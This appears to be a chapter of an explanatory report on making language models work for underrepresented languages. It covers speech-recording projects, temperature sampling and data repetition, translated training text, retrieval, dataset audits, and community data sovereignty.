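New seeds do little for languages that people speak but seldom write online, so several projects record speech. Project Vaani in India, which Google funds, asks people to describe pictures in their own language. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 158,441 speakers from 165 districts, with about 200 hours from each. Universities and other organizations in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa run African Next Voices, which has recorded 9,000 hours of conversation, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes another collection, which the company made with African institutions over three years.

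| Project | Languages | Hours recorded | Hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaani | 109 | 31,270 | 2,067 |
| African Next Voices | 18 | 9,000 | – |
| WAXAL | 21 | Over 11,000 | About 1,250 |

Recordings help software recognize speech, so people who find typing difficult can use a chatbot. When Pulikodan and colleagues trained existing speech recognition models further on Vaani recordings, the models made fewer errors in all six languages tested. Models trained on Hindi from one state also worked better in nearby states than in distant ones, so it matters where recordings come from, even within one language.

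Speech adds much less information to a language model's training text. At 150 words a minute, Vaani's transcribed hours contain about 19 million words, while the Olmo 3 corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens. Vaani's speakers are describing pictures, so they have little reason to mention their symptoms. Some African Next Voices recordings come from health settings, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, so that dataset may be more useful for medicine.

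Collecting speech directly doesn't guarantee balance either. The state-by-state figures in Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* add up to nearly 15,000 hours of Hindi, about 48% of the total, but only about ten minutes of Agariya. Vaani spreads its recording evenly across districts and lets people choose which language to speak, so it collects Hindi in almost every state.

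African Next Voices received a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, which is about $240 per hour of speech, or $120,000 per language. Meta also contributed, so the full cost was higher. Recording a language with a few thousand speakers in remote villages would probably cost more per hour.

In September 2026, 60 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, agreed to coordinate work of this kind. Within five years, they aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists four areas of work: open language data, honest measurement of progress, working tools, and safe use. The partners plan to settle the coalition's structure and governance within a year. Pollard (2026)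 reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track each partner's commitments.

The goal does not specify how well the tools must work. A chatbot that spoke fluent Wolof but often missed danger signs in a sick child could count as a success, unless the coalition's benchmarks test for such errors. The partners' joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), also acknowledges that people will need electricity, an internet connection and a cheap device.

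### Repeating scarce text

A developer can also train on the existing text in a small language more often, using *temperature sampling*. (This is different from the temperature setting that controls how a finished model chooses its words.) If a language makes up a share q of the corpus, the developer draws its text in proportion to q^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The language's new share is

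q^α / Σ q_j^α, where the sum covers every language j in the corpus

Suppose a corpus has two languages, at 99% and 1%, and α is 0.3. Then 0.99^0.3 is about 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 is about 0.251, so the smaller language's new share is 0.251 / (0.997 + 0.251), or about 20%. If the developer trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains, training uses each text in the smaller language about 20 times, but only about 81% of the text in the larger one. The table shows the effect of other values of α.

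| α | Smaller language's share | Times the model reads each of its texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

Gaps between real languages can be much larger. English has roughly 10,000 times as many pages as Amharic in Common Crawl. Setting α to 0.3 would reduce that ratio to about 16 in the training mix, but training would use each Amharic page about 630 times as often as each English one.

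Repetition on that scale would not work. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 small models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. Their main experiments mixed a limited amount of German, as little as 50 million tokens, with unlimited English. The best results came from repeating the German up to 15 to 20 times, depending on model size and training length. Results were similar with French and Swahili. Earlier work on repeating a whole corpus had found little loss up to about four passes. The researchers think mixtures tolerate more repetition because the English keeps supplying new text.

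In their formula, r passes through a scarce text are worth

1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

times as much as one pass, where r₁ sets how quickly the benefit fades. If r₁ were 10, 20 passes would be worth 9.5 times as much as one, and 40 passes only 10.8 times. In practice, too many passes made the models worse, because they memorized the text. Over long training runs, using the best 10% of pages also worked better than repeating the best 1%, so filtering less aggressively can be a better way to get more from scarce text.

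Developers can limit repetition by changing α during training. *mmBERT* (2025), which describes a multilingual text-analysis model, lowers α from 0.7 to 0.3 in steps and adds smaller languages later, so the model goes through those languages' text only about five times.

### Do small languages make large ones worse?

Extra training on one language can make a model worse at others, because all of them share the model's parameters. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares α values of 0.7 and 0.3 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where a lower α gives smaller languages more weight. With the lower value, perplexity on a low-resource language fell from 3.55 to 3.22, but perplexity on one of the high-resource languages rose from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the larger languages, so they chose not to give the smaller ones extra weight.

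The number of languages may matter less than how a developer balances them. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English was always 40% of the text, while the number of other languages ranged from 25 to 400.

| Other languages | English test score, natural proportions | English test score, α of about 0.3 |
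|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Adding hundreds of languages hardly affected English, but English scores were about six or seven points lower with temperature sampling. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German, whose share temperature sampling reduces. They also think the method repeats too much noisy text in the smallest languages, and they recommend spending money on cleaner text instead. But with 25 languages, the two models were about equally good at predicting English text, so the gap in their test scores remains puzzling.

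Training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another, and *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated by how much. English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of 30 languages, and the benefit tended to be larger between languages with the same script. Amharic may benefit less than most, because few other languages use its script and none of them has much text online.

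A larger model can reduce the competition among languages. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, studied models that contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They went from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of training text for the original 12 the same. Performance on those 12 got worse, but the loss rose 83% less in a model with 32 experts than in an ordinary one. Even when developers offset the average increase in loss, many of the original languages can still end up worse off.

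Extra experts add little computation but need a lot of memory. The largest model in the study used 1.15 billion parameters for each token but had to store 21.23 billion. A data center can easily hold a model this large, but an ordinary computer in a rural clinic might not.

### Translating text from English

Machine translation can produce far more text than volunteers can collect. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages. The Maltese translation has 182 times as much text as a leading open collection of native Maltese web pages.

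One study compared models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on either translated or native text, in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations needed 72% less text to match the final scores of the native-text models, and scored about 15% higher when both were trained on the same amount of text.

These results probably overstate the value of translation itself. The English pages had already passed a strict quality filter, so the translations may have started from better material than the native pages. Many multilingual tests are also translated from English, which could favour models trained on translated text. On Norwegian tests of idioms and local knowledge, models trained on native text did better.

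Translation with large language models took about 3.1 million hours on powerful AI chips. Much smaller translation programs covered all 36 languages. In Swedish, the one language where Idahl and colleagues compared every system, the smaller programs produced training text as good as the large models did. But all five languages in the main comparison are European and have plenty of text, and a small language may have no good translation program.

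Translated text also tends to differ from what native speakers write. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found that models trained on text translated into English were worse at predicting native English and at judging which sentences sound correct. Translating into English is easier than translating into smaller languages, so the effect could be worse for models trained on text translated into those languages.

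Developers can reduce this problem by training on translations first and then on native text. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), models trained this way matched or beat models trained only on the same amount of native Indonesian or Tamil text. Translation was less useful for culturally sensitive tasks. Models first trained on native text were 3 to 11 points more accurate at recognizing abusive language in Indonesian than models first trained on translations.

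The same weakness could be dangerous in medicine. A page translated into perfect Swahili can still give a reader in Tanzania instructions to dial 911 or check with an insurer. Translated pages are also unlikely to contain local expressions such as "thrown away water", from the Malawian example, because translation software will use such an expression only if it has already learned it.

### Changing the answers without changing the corpus

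Post-training can change how a model uses what it has learned. Models have often learned more than their default answers show, as with GPT-4o's British English, so a developer could use post-training to make better answers the default. For example, the developer could reward a model for asking where a patient lives before it recommends a drug.

Post-training needs far fewer examples than pretraining, but somebody has to write or rate them. A health worker who speaks Wolof would be a good choice, but may already be overworked. Post-training is also an unreliable way to teach missing facts, and extra medical training sometimes makes a model worse (see the previous section).

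*Retrieval* is better suited to missing facts. Software searches a collection of trusted documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from a national malaria guideline that appeared rarely or never in its training data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models relevant passages along with trivia questions, accuracy depended much less on how many documents about the answer had been in the training data. A health ministry can update a guideline in one day, without waiting for a company to train a new model.

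Penda Health's tool in Nairobi used a simpler version of this idea, with summaries of Kenyan guidelines. But the trials tested the tool as a whole, so they cannot show how much the guidelines contributed.

Retrieval also fails if the search finds the wrong document. Software that reads "thrown away water" literally might retrieve advice on water shortages, and the model would then give a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. Nor can retrieval supply local knowledge that nobody has written down. A national guideline may list the recommended drugs but not which ones the nearest clinic has in stock this week.

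### Finding out who is missing

Funders need to know where the gaps are before they can fill them. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) used software to find 13,462 records of language datasets in research papers, and checked which countries' people or text each one represented. Of 197 countries, 39 had no dataset that the papers explicitly linked to them, and 121 had ten or fewer. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36% of the links.

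These figures reflect gaps in documentation as well as in data. Only 18% of the records could be explicitly linked to any country. When the researchers included likely links, the number of countries without a dataset fell from 39 to 29. A smaller list, which they compiled by hand from a wider range of sources, included datasets explicitly linked to 192 countries. Better labels could therefore close many of the apparent gaps, at much lower cost than new recordings.

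Some governments now require more disclosure. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the types and sources of data, including the main web domains from which a company scraped text.

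This should help outsiders, since Islam and Zaman found that even developers of open models seldom document their training text adequately. But a list of domains does not show who wrote the pages, which pages remained after filtering or how often the developer repeated them.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle text, images and other kinds of data, focuses more on outcomes. It recommends that governments require independent audits after a model is released for large-scale use in health. Auditors should publish separate results by user group, such as by age, race or disability. Such audits would detect harm whatever its cause, but the guidance is not binding.

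Such audits need a lot of data. If a chatbot made serious errors in 5% of answers for one group and 10% for another, an auditor would need about 430 answers for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An audit of ten language groups would need about 4,300 answers, and clinicians who know each language would have to check them.

### When inclusion does harm

People may have good reasons to stay out of a corpus. More data about a group can help others identify, monitor or sell to its members. For example, each Vaani recording comes with the speaker's gender, district, postcode and languages. These details help researchers check how representative the recordings are, but they could also make a speaker of a rare language easier to identify. The risk would be greater for recordings about HIV or abortion than for descriptions of a picture.

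Inclusion can also become extraction, in which outsiders take a community's language and keep most of the benefit. Nwatu and colleagues found that foreign institutions often produce the data about a country. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, most datasets about the country involved no domestic institution. Only 22% of the datasets about Nigeria involved a Nigerian institution. These figures do not prove exploitation, because researchers at foreign institutions may have worked closely with local people, and some may be from the country themselves.

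Asking individuals for permission solves part of the problem. Pollard describes the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms. Skrenta (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl now has an opt-out registry and is helping to develop a standard way for publishers to state how others may use their content. But an opt-out mainly protects people who know it exists and control a website, so it does little for a village that appears in a charity's reports.

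Supporters of *Indigenous data sovereignty* argue that Indigenous peoples should have collective control over data about their members, lands and languages. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out four principles known as CARE: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These principles apply even when each speaker has agreed to be recorded, because one speaker cannot decide alone what a company may do with a language that belongs to everyone who speaks it.

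A community can use its own license to control how its data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition software. It did not make the recordings freely available. Its license, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, is meant to ensure that projects using the data benefit Māori people. The speed of collection suggests that local control need not discourage people from taking part.

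The Gates coalition promises both open licenses and respect for data sovereignty, which can conflict. Vaani's license lets anyone reuse its recordings, even for profit, if they give credit. A small Indian company can therefore use the same data as Google, but speakers cannot later decide that only local companies may use it. A restrictive license gives a community more bargaining power, but it is expensive to enforce against a company that keeps its training data secret. Such a license may also keep the language out of the most widely used models. A community can start with a restrictive license and open its recordings later, but it has little hope of removing them from models already trained on them.
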